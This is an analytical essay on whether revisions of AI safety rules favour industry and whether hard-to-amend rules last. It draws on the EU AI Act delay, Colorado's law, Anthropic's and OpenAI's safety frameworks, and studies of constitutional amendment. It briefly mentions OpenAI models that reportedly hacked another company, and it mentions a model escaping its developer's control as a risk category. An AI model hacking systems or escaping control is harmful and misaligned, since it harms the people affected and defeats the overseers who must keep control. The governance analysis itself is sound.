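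To show regulatory capture, Carpenter and Moss require a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it, and evidence that industry action plausibly caused much of the shift. A record of lobbying is not enough. Causation is usually the hardest part to show, because it depends on what officials would have done if nobody had lobbied.

### The EU's delay

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, Regulation 2026/1744 took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cooley explains. The regulation also moved the date for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

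The official reason was that technical standards were late. The Act states its duties in general terms, and companies can show that they comply by following detailed standards from European standards bodies. The Commission had asked for these standards by April 2025.

Industry had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period, but the Commission proposed the delay that November. A month earlier, two groups that track corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had put the digital industry's EU lobbying budget at €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023. That figure covers lobbying on all digital laws, so it is weak evidence of how hard companies pushed on this one.

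The companies also asked to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties started in August 2025 as planned. They relied mainly on a code of practice, which was ready, rather than on the missing standards, so the different outcomes fit the official explanation.

The delay in the standards only partly explains the final dates. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties soon after the standards became available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council fixed those dates instead, which gives companies certainty but means that the duties will wait even if the standards arrive early. Industry also has influence over the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies supplied 55 per cent of the 143 members of the committee drafting them. That doesn't show that anyone worked slowly on purpose,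 but if a law could not start until the committee finished its work, companies would have a way to postpone it.

Some of the changes are unrelated to late standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a narrower definition of "safety component", which excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery now falls mostly under its own sector's rules. Companies also have a weaker duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

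The same regulation tightened the law elsewhere. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban includes systems designed for other purposes if they could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation also made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and gave it clearer powers to inspect premises. Parliament and the Council refused to let companies skip public registration when they decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list poses little risk.

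The delay will have a lasting effect, because a system that reaches the market before the new date must comply only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems that public authorities use must still comply by August 2030.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, the EU case shows a shift away from the Act's protective purpose and plenty of industry action, but late technical standards could explain most of the delay even without lobbying. The narrower definitions are more plausible examples of capture. The duties on developers of the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, did not change.

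### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It covered businesses that used AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education or finance (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). It required them to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems every year, inform consumers, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

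Companies opposed the law, and Governor Jared Polis also had reservations. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department intervened. On 14 May a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced it, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

The revision kept the duties to inform people but narrowed them. Businesses must still tell people when automated technology plays a significant part in such a decision. If the decision goes against them, people can get an explanation, correct mistaken data and ask for human review. The revision removed the general duty to prevent discrimination by AI, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes and yearly assessments, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

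Colorado's replacement of its AI law is closer to capture than the EU's delay. It removed the main duties that companies had objected to, and missing standards don't explain the removal. It also came before any business had to comply, so legislators were acting on predictions about the law's costs rather than experience. But Governor Polis had doubts from the day he signed the original, and the federal government was attacking state AI laws for its own reasons. Either might have been enough to change the law without pressure from companies.

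### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company that revises its own safety framework has no regulator to capture, because it holds the amendment power. For example, Anthropic, a developer with a strong public commitment to safety, has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in less than three years.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Starting point |
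| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception for competitors' behaviour, makes testing rules less specific | Mostly looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold, drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the required security | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Ends the pause commitment, adds regular risk reports and public goals | Weaker limits, more disclosure |
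| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the automated-research threshold, requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

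Anthropic widened its exception for competitors' behaviour in stages. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the 2023 version of the policy, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

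The main text of version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still strict. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, the company had to pause the training until that security was in place. If temporary protections failed, it had to withdraw a released model or delete a stored one.

Some of the smaller changes came at convenient times for Anthropic. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard to exclude some insiders, eight days before Anthropic first released a model under that standard. Anthropic argued that these insiders did not significantly affect the danger. Either argument may be right, but if a regulator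 had controlled the rules, Anthropic would have had to convince it before they changed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ended the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for action by other companies and governments. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company alone might be unable to put some of the stronger safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND had described one security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

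The central argument for removing the promise is that if Anthropic paused and less careful developers did not, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before facing the circumstances that would have justified breaking it.

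Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), at first disliked the change because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy it. They came to see it more favourably because the exception had always made the promise conditional and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new risk reports, although Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress.

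Another of Anthropic's reasons for revising the policy was reportedly that the old version discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could force a costly pause. Later events give this some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold is roughly the point at which AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic might have been slower to say so if the announcement had triggered a pause.

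That announcement also shows what the revision removed. At a comparable threshold, the 2025 versions required Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop theft by states, or pause. Version 3.4 calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the behaviour of Anthropic's models, and reports that outsiders review. It recommends the stronger security for the whole industry but does not bind Anthropic to it.

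Anthropic had also changed the threshold. On 8 July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were keeping overall progress steady. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. But most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Because 1.97 is so close to two, small changes in the definition can decide whether the threshold counts as crossed.

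Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, which the board must approve. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, but does not need approval from the trust or from anyone outside the company.

Anthropic has since acted more strictly than its written rules require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models. During the delay, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company is moving over 100 more employees into safety and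 security work.

A company that cared only about loosening its rules would not have done this. But the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislation to require, and Anthropic can end it at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the measures "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise. Anthropic's share price rose about 7 per cent on the news, so this pause did not test what the company would do if investors objected.

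### OpenAI's framework and California's rule

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has moved in a similar direction. The December 2023 version barred the release of any model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

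If several companies have such clauses, one company relaxing its rules can lead another to relax its own. OpenAI's last condition limits this, since OpenAI may lower its standard toward a careless rival's but must keep it higher than the rival's. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the conditions hold, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee.

California's SB 53 makes these revisions visible without restricting their content. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, review them at least once a year, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer can comply by publishing a weaker framework and honestly explaining that competition made the old one too expensive. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy alone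 may not trigger the publication requirement.

### Draft rules and whaling votes

The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied business influence in a larger sample of rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. The study compared the drafts and final versions of more than 30 rules that had attracted little public attention, and classified almost 1,700 comments by what their writers wanted. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. They responded more strongly to businesses when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

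This fits the theory that industry does best when few others are watching, and California's privacy agency weakened its draft after businesses dominated the early comments. But the study could not show that the changes harmed the public. Agencies may have changed their drafts because businesses had better information about what would work.

A regulated party can also change who votes. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority of the votes cast. In 1982 it voted by 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling, one vote more than it needed. Its membership had roughly doubled over the previous few years, partly because conservationists had encouraged countries with no whaling industry to join.

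Japan, which wanted whaling to resume, later did the same. Many small states in the Caribbean, the Pacific and West Africa joined the commission and voted with Japan while receiving Japanese fisheries aid. A senior Japanese fisheries official said in 2001 that aid was one of the few tools the country had for winning support, though the government denied buying votes. In 2006 Japan's side passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the suspension was no longer necessary.

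That declaration had no legal effect. With 32 countries opposed, Japan's side would have needed 96 votes to lift the suspension, 63 more than it had. The three-quarters rule made recruiting that many countries far too expensive, but the campaign would have succeeded under a simple majority rule. MIRI's book-site treaty would let a simple majority of the council members voting raise the training limit, so it is much more exposed to such a campaign.

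The intent and the industry interest are clear in the whaling case, but both sides recruited countries to join the commission. Someone who thinks limited whaling is harmless could argue that conservationists captured the commission first. We cannot use Carpenter and Moss's standard to settle that dispute without agreement about what the commission is for.

### Revisions that tightened the rules

AI rules have also become stricter over the industry's objections. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. SB 315 is a new law, not a revision, but Illinois legislators could start from California's SB 53 and add a duty it lacks.

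New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that cut the maximum to $1 million.

Public attention may explain some of these differences better than whether a rule is being enacted or revised. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after its models had hacked another company. The EU banned "nudifier" apps in the same regulation that relaxed its technical definitions. Voters easily understand a hack or a fake nude image, but few notice a narrower definition of a machine part. If public attention is the better explanation, industry should have most success changing dates, definitions and exemptions. Many revisions to computation limits and testing rules would also take these forms.

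### Election spending and the leaked bill

Companies can also influence a revision by helping to elect the people who will vote on it. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light national rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

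Nobody can infer the effect of this money from the amounts spent. Its main influence may be on legislators who never propose a rule because they fear becoming the next target, which leaves no vote to study. The spending also shows that companies in the industry do not always want the same thing, so a researcher has to say which companies captured a rule and which lost.

Anthropic's position became harder to describe in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model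 escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's new audits. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but not needed a licence, and developers could have paid them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid, are a reason to take that objection seriously.

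Critics found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, on licensing evaluators and blocking models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would override. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. At the end of November, Amodei publicly proposed broader rules, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

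The draft is evidence about secrecy rather than an instance of capture, because it was a proposal and changed no law. While the text was confidential, a company that campaigns for safety rules offered legislators terms that many safety advocates thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Within days of the text's publication, the company promised changes, but only to the wording on state laws.

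### What would settle the question

The AI cases are too few and too mixed to show that revision generally favours industry. In these cases, companies often get part of what they ask for, and they do best on technical matters. The argument for entrenchment depends on whether companies do better at revision than they did when legislators first wrote the rules, which these cases cannot show.

Researchers could compare enactment with revision by listing the changes that companies requested at each stage and recording which ones they got. People who did not know who had made each request could judge in advance whether it would serve or harm the rule's stated purpose. If companies really won 40 per cent of their harmful requests at enactment and 60 per cent at revision, a study would need about 95 such requests from each stage to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No single AI law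 has been revised often enough to supply that many, so the study would have to pool many laws or include older industries.

The EU will provide an earlier test of one official explanation, that it delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the duties start that December, this explanation will look much more credible. If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the duties again, lobbying will be the more likely explanation.

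## Do hard-to-change rules last longer, or do they break

If revision does tend to favour industry, entrenching a safety rule could help protect it, but only if people keep obeying a rule they can no longer change. They might instead persuade a judge to read it differently, let it go out of date or replace the whole regime. AI rules are too new to show how often this happens. National constitutions are the best substitute evidence, because countries have adopted hundreds of them with very different amendment rules. Only 14 of about 900 have reached their hundredth year, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

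### Whether strict rules reduce amendments

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz (1994) examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. An equation combining a constitution's length and the difficulty of its amendment rule gave amendment rates close to the real ones. Long constitutions contain more details that go out of date, so they need more amendments, while strict rules reduce the number that pass.

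In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) looked at 790 past and present constitutions and found no statistically significant effect of the amendment rule. They argued that a country's "amendment culture" matters more, meaning its people's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the subject. They measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

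That measure has odd results. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the United States never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, so by this measure Americans have no culture of amendment. Countries also often copy the old amendment rule into a new constitution, and then the measure of culture partly reflects the rule. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoided this problem by using separate indices of national culture, for up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. Individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amended more often, and societies that dislike uncertainty amended less. So culture probably matters, but the rule could too.

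Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, replied that rigidity does matter. He studied only the 94 countries that were democracies in 2013, since a dictator can ignore an amendment rule. His strictness index adds up the share of votes a change needs from each elected body and from the public. Greece requires three fifths of one parliament and, after an election, half of the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Scores range from 0.5 to 1.51.

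The average democracy passed amendments in 28 per cent of years, or about once every three and a half years. An increase of one standard deviation in the strictness of the amendment rules was associated with about 0.06 fewer amendments a year. Adding a referendum raises the strictness index by roughly two standard deviations, which would lengthen the average gap between amendments to a little over six years.

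Tsebelis also asked experts on each country to rate how important its amendments were. For the most important ones, the evidence that strict rules lower the average rate is weaker (p = 0.07), but the difference in spread is very clear: nearly all countries with strict rules make such changes rarely, while the rate varies a great deal among countries with easy rules. An easy rule allows change but doesn't cause it. California's legislators, for example, could have closed the gap in SB 53 by an ordinary vote and didn't.

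The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the larger one includes dictatorships and Tsebelis's leaves them out. A domestic AI law in a country with independent courts resembles Tsebelis's cases, while a treaty among governments that sometimes ignore their own law is closer to the larger sample, in which the written rule predicted little.

The election between Greece's two votes on an amendment was supposed to give the public a say, but constitutional amendments normally play no part in Greek elections, according to Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*. Requiring a second vote after an election may therefore protect an AI limit less than its supporters hope. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament can change the constitution by ordinary vote, but politicians' own restraint makes some changes difficult.

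### Whether easy amendment keeps a constitution alive

A constitution that people rarely amend may still be short-lived. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) recorded 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82. The average lifespan was 17 years. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, and only 19 per cent could be expected to last 50. Constitutions in democracies last 43 years on average, according to the constitutional scholar Richard Albert in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*.

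Elkins and his co-authors estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. They used a survival model, which estimates the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and took account of wars, coups, changes of regime, wealth and ethnic division. They measured how easy each constitution was to amend by estimating how features such as the required majority affected the chance of an amendment, with other conditions held constant.

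Their explanation centres on presidents who want more power than the constitution allows. If a president can amend the constitution, it survives in a changed form, but if amendment is blocked, the president may replace it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run again. In Peru and Venezuela, opponents in the legislature blocked amendment, so Alberto Fujimori and Hugo Chávez oversaw new constitutions with longer presidential terms.

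In the first three countries, the constitution outlasted the limit on the president. A safety regime could likewise keep its treaty and council but lose its training limit, so how long a document lasts is a poor measure of the protection it gives.

*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that the risk of replacement falls as a constitution becomes easier to amend, then rises again when amendment is very easy. The risk was lowest near the middle of their scale, at about India's score. Tsebelis doubts this finding because the scale relies partly on how often countries actually amended their constitutions, and because the data include dictatorships. Of the nine constitutions over 100 years old among the democracies he studied, six had easy amendment rules and three had strict ones. He treats this as only suggestive because the count leaves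 out constitutions that are no longer in force.

### Why the cause is hard to show

Countries choose their own amendment rules, and the reasons for the choice may also affect how long the constitution lasts. Parties that trust each other can accept an easy rule, while former enemies may insist on a strict one. Suppose 100 countries have high trust and 70 per cent of their constitutions reach age 50, whatever the rule. Another 100 have low trust, and 20 per cent of their constitutions reach that age. If 80 of the high-trust countries and 20 of the low-trust ones choose easy rules, 60 per cent of constitutions with easy rules will reach 50, compared with 30 per cent of those with strict rules. Easy rules would seem to double the survival rate even though they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for wars and wealth, but they have no good measure of how much the parties trusted each other in,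 say, 1850.

Part of the link also follows from the definitions. Elkins and his co-authors count a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing procedure and as a replacement if they did not. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, and a stricter rule might have counted those overhauls as replacements. The definitions probably explain only some of the result, because most amendments change much less than replacements do. Across 92 features of the text, a constitution's correlation with its previous version is 0.98 after a year of amendments and 0.53 after a replacement.

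Single examples don't settle the question either. International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) credits flexibility for the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution. But the only older constitution on its list, the United States', is famously hard to amend. Norway's formal rule is also not especially loose, since an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in a parliament elected after the amendment was proposed.

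### What people do when they cannot amend

Americans replaced their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, partly because it was too hard to amend. Amendments required the consent of all 13 states, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a national tax on imports. The delegates who met in 1787 ignored the unanimity rule when they wrote a new constitution, declaring that it would take effect once nine states ratified it. Rhode Island did not join until 1790.

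A court can remove a rule while leaving its text in place. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, made that limit unamendable and stripped citizenship from anyone who promoted re-election. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, whose opponents accused him of seeking a referendum to stay in power. In 2014, members of the governing party asked the Supreme Court to set the limit aside, and on 22 April 2015 its constitutional chamber unanimously did so (Marsteintredet 2015, *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions*).

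The judges reasoned that the ban violated free speech and other human rights, and that Honduran democracy had become stable enough to do without it. They left the other unamendable clauses in force. According to *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits* (Landau and Sheppard, 2015), Congress had illegally replaced four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress at the time, and president of the country when the court ruled. One judge reportedly tried to withdraw his vote the next day, which would have sent the case to the full court, but the others would not let him. Hernández ran again in 2017, and ConstitutionNet reported deadly violence after the disputed election.

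The clause's strictness may have contributed to this outcome. A truth commission had warned after 2009 that unamendable clauses leave no lawful way to change a disputed rule. But a president with friendly judges could probably have evaded an ordinary term limit too. Landau and Sheppard mention that Ecuador's court let its president abolish term limits through the easiest amendment procedure, although the constitution fairly clearly required a harder one. An AI treaty that entrenches a training limit therefore also has to protect how its interpreters are appointed.

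Regulators can reinterpret a rule more gradually. In 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. Section 20 barred most large banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities. The Federal Reserve later decided that a subsidiary was not "engaged principally" if its restricted business brought in less than a set share of its revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* reports that this limit was initially between 5 and 10 per cent and rose to 25 per cent in 1996.

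The wording of Section 20 stayed the same while the limit on restricted business rose from 5 per cent to 10 and then 25 per cent. For a subsidiary that earned $900 million from permitted business, this raised the amount of restricted business allowed from about $47 million to $100 million and then $300 million.

The timing suggests the Federal Reserve was doing what Congress would not. The San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* explains that the Federal Reserve proposed looser restrictions after Congress failed to repeal the act, when the busiest subsidiaries were close to the 10 per cent limit. Courts mostly accepted the Federal Reserve's interpretations. By the time Congress repealed Section 20 and a related section in 1999, the Federal Reserve had approved applications involving at least 41 such subsidiaries.

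It is unclear whether this harmed the public, because economists still disagree about how much the repeal contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators now have less freedom to reinterpret a statute, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. That would make it harder for an AI regulator to weaken a definition, but also harder to extend one to a new danger.

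Companies may not need any official to reinterpret a rule if they can let its effect weaken while its text stays the same. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes how this happened with a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Many employers then switched to such plans, so state rules covered fewer and fewer workers. To keep this advantage, employers only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which they did fairly easily.

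Hacker argues that the route people take depends on how hard it is to pass new laws and how much freedom the existing rule gives those who apply it. Applied to AI, his scheme suggests that the parts of one regime would weaken in different ways:

| | Rule leaves little discretion | Rule leaves much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| New laws are hard to pass | Drift, as methods improve under a fixed training limit | Reinterpretation, as reviewers accept weaker safety cases |
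| New laws are easy to pass | A new scheme beside the old one, such as a fast-track licence | Open revision or repeal |

Governments that can't amend an agreement can also sign a separate one. In December 2011 Britain blocked an amendment to the EU treaties that would have tightened limits on government borrowing. Within three months, 25 of the other 26 members had signed a separate treaty with much the same content, which needed only 12 ratifications to take effect. Getting around the veto led to stricter rules in this case, but the same method would help less with a limit on superintelligence, because a single country outside the agreement could defeat the limit.

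### Where strict rules held

Colombia's presidential term limit survived a challenge much like the one in Honduras. Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, had already won an amendment allowing a second term. In 2010 his supporters wanted a referendum on a third, but the Constitutional Court rejected it by seven votes to two, and Uribe left office. Colombia's presidents nominate candidates for only a third of the court's seats, so Uribe could not easily fill it with allies.

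Mexico's ban on re-election has held longer. Elkins and his co-authors attribute this to the enormous legitimacy of the 1917 constitution. Congress did relax the ban in the 1920s so that a former president, Álvaro Obregón, could return. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office, and Congress restored the full ban in 1933. The ruling party's politicians also had a practical reason to keep it, since each president's departure opened the presidency to someone else.

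Italian Prime Minister Matteo Renzi wanted to reduce the Senate's powers. Tsebelis explains that two thirds of the senators would never have agreed, so Renzi used an alternative procedure that required a referendum, and voters rejected the plan in 2016. Chileans voted by a large majority in 2020 to replace their constitution, then rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023. The old constitution survived because most voters disliked each replacement even more.

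In these cases, someone the president or prime minister didn't control could refuse the change, and in Mexico powerful people also gained from the rule. An AI limit could have similar defenders if companies that complied with it would lose business to a rival that got an exemption. It would have fewer defenders if every leading developer expected to profit from the same loosening.

### How far this applies to AI

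The lifespan figures are a poor guide to how long an AI rule would last. They describe whole constitutions, which cover subjects from courts to taxes, and people rarely replace one because of a single clause. Presidential term limits are a closer comparison because each is a short, precise rule that restrains a powerful person who has a strong reason to remove it, as a limit on AI training would restrain a leading developer or government.

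People can also see when a president stays in office too long. Elkins and his co-authors argue that a written constitution works partly because it defines what counts as a violation, so that citizens can resist together. A company could break a training limit inside a guarded data centre without anyone outside noticing. An AI rule would therefore need inspections before public support could protect it in the same way. Without inspections, developers could break the rule long before anyone tried to repeal it.

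Safety rules also need correction much sooner than constitutions do. Democracies normally amend their constitutions once every three and a half years. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed limit on training computation would become about 50 times looser in effect in that time. A pace of amendment that is moderate for a constitution may therefore be dangerously slow for a computation limit, unless the limit tightens automatically.

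Constitutions and AI treaties differ most in what happens after they collapse. France has replaced its constitution many times and is still a prosperous democracy. If a strict AI treaty lasted 20 years on average before collapsing, and governments then needed a year to agree on another, the world would have no limit for about 5 per cent of the time. In the earlier voting model, a council with a one-way change rule spent the same share of its years under a harmfully loosened limit, but a loosened limit still prohibits something. If a developer could build a system that nobody can control in one year without a limit, a strict treaty has to be much less likely to collapse than most constitutions have been.

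This is a reason to give governments a lawful way to correct the limit, especially to tighten it, but a weaker reason to make loosening easy. The cases where people got around a strict rule do not show that a rule that was easier to change would have protected the public better, since in several of them it would have led to the same loosening sooner.

### What data on AI rules would settle it

Researchers would need to follow individual provisions rather than whole laws. For each provision, they would record the amendment rule, when somebody first identified a serious mistake, and when officials corrected it. As in the comparison of legal forms, they would count a provision as failed if its text survived but companies no longer obeyed it.

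The EU's AI Act is a good place to start because it contains both easy-to-change and hard-to-change rules, and they face the same courts and companies. The Commission can change the computation threshold itself, but changing the list of banned practices takes full legislation. If hard-to-change rules last, developers should still be obeying them years from now, with few new exceptions. If they break, they should be reinterpreted and neglected more than the easy-to-change ones. Here too, the fairest comparison would use provisions that legislators nearly put in the other group.

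Suppose a strict amendment rule halves the yearly chance that a provision fails, from 10 per cent to 5. Researchers would then have to follow about 200 provisions for five years, half of them under the strict rule, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Provisions in the same law often fail together, so researchers would probably need more of them, from several countries. They would also have to count failures that officials repaired within months separately from those that let a developer build something dangerous.
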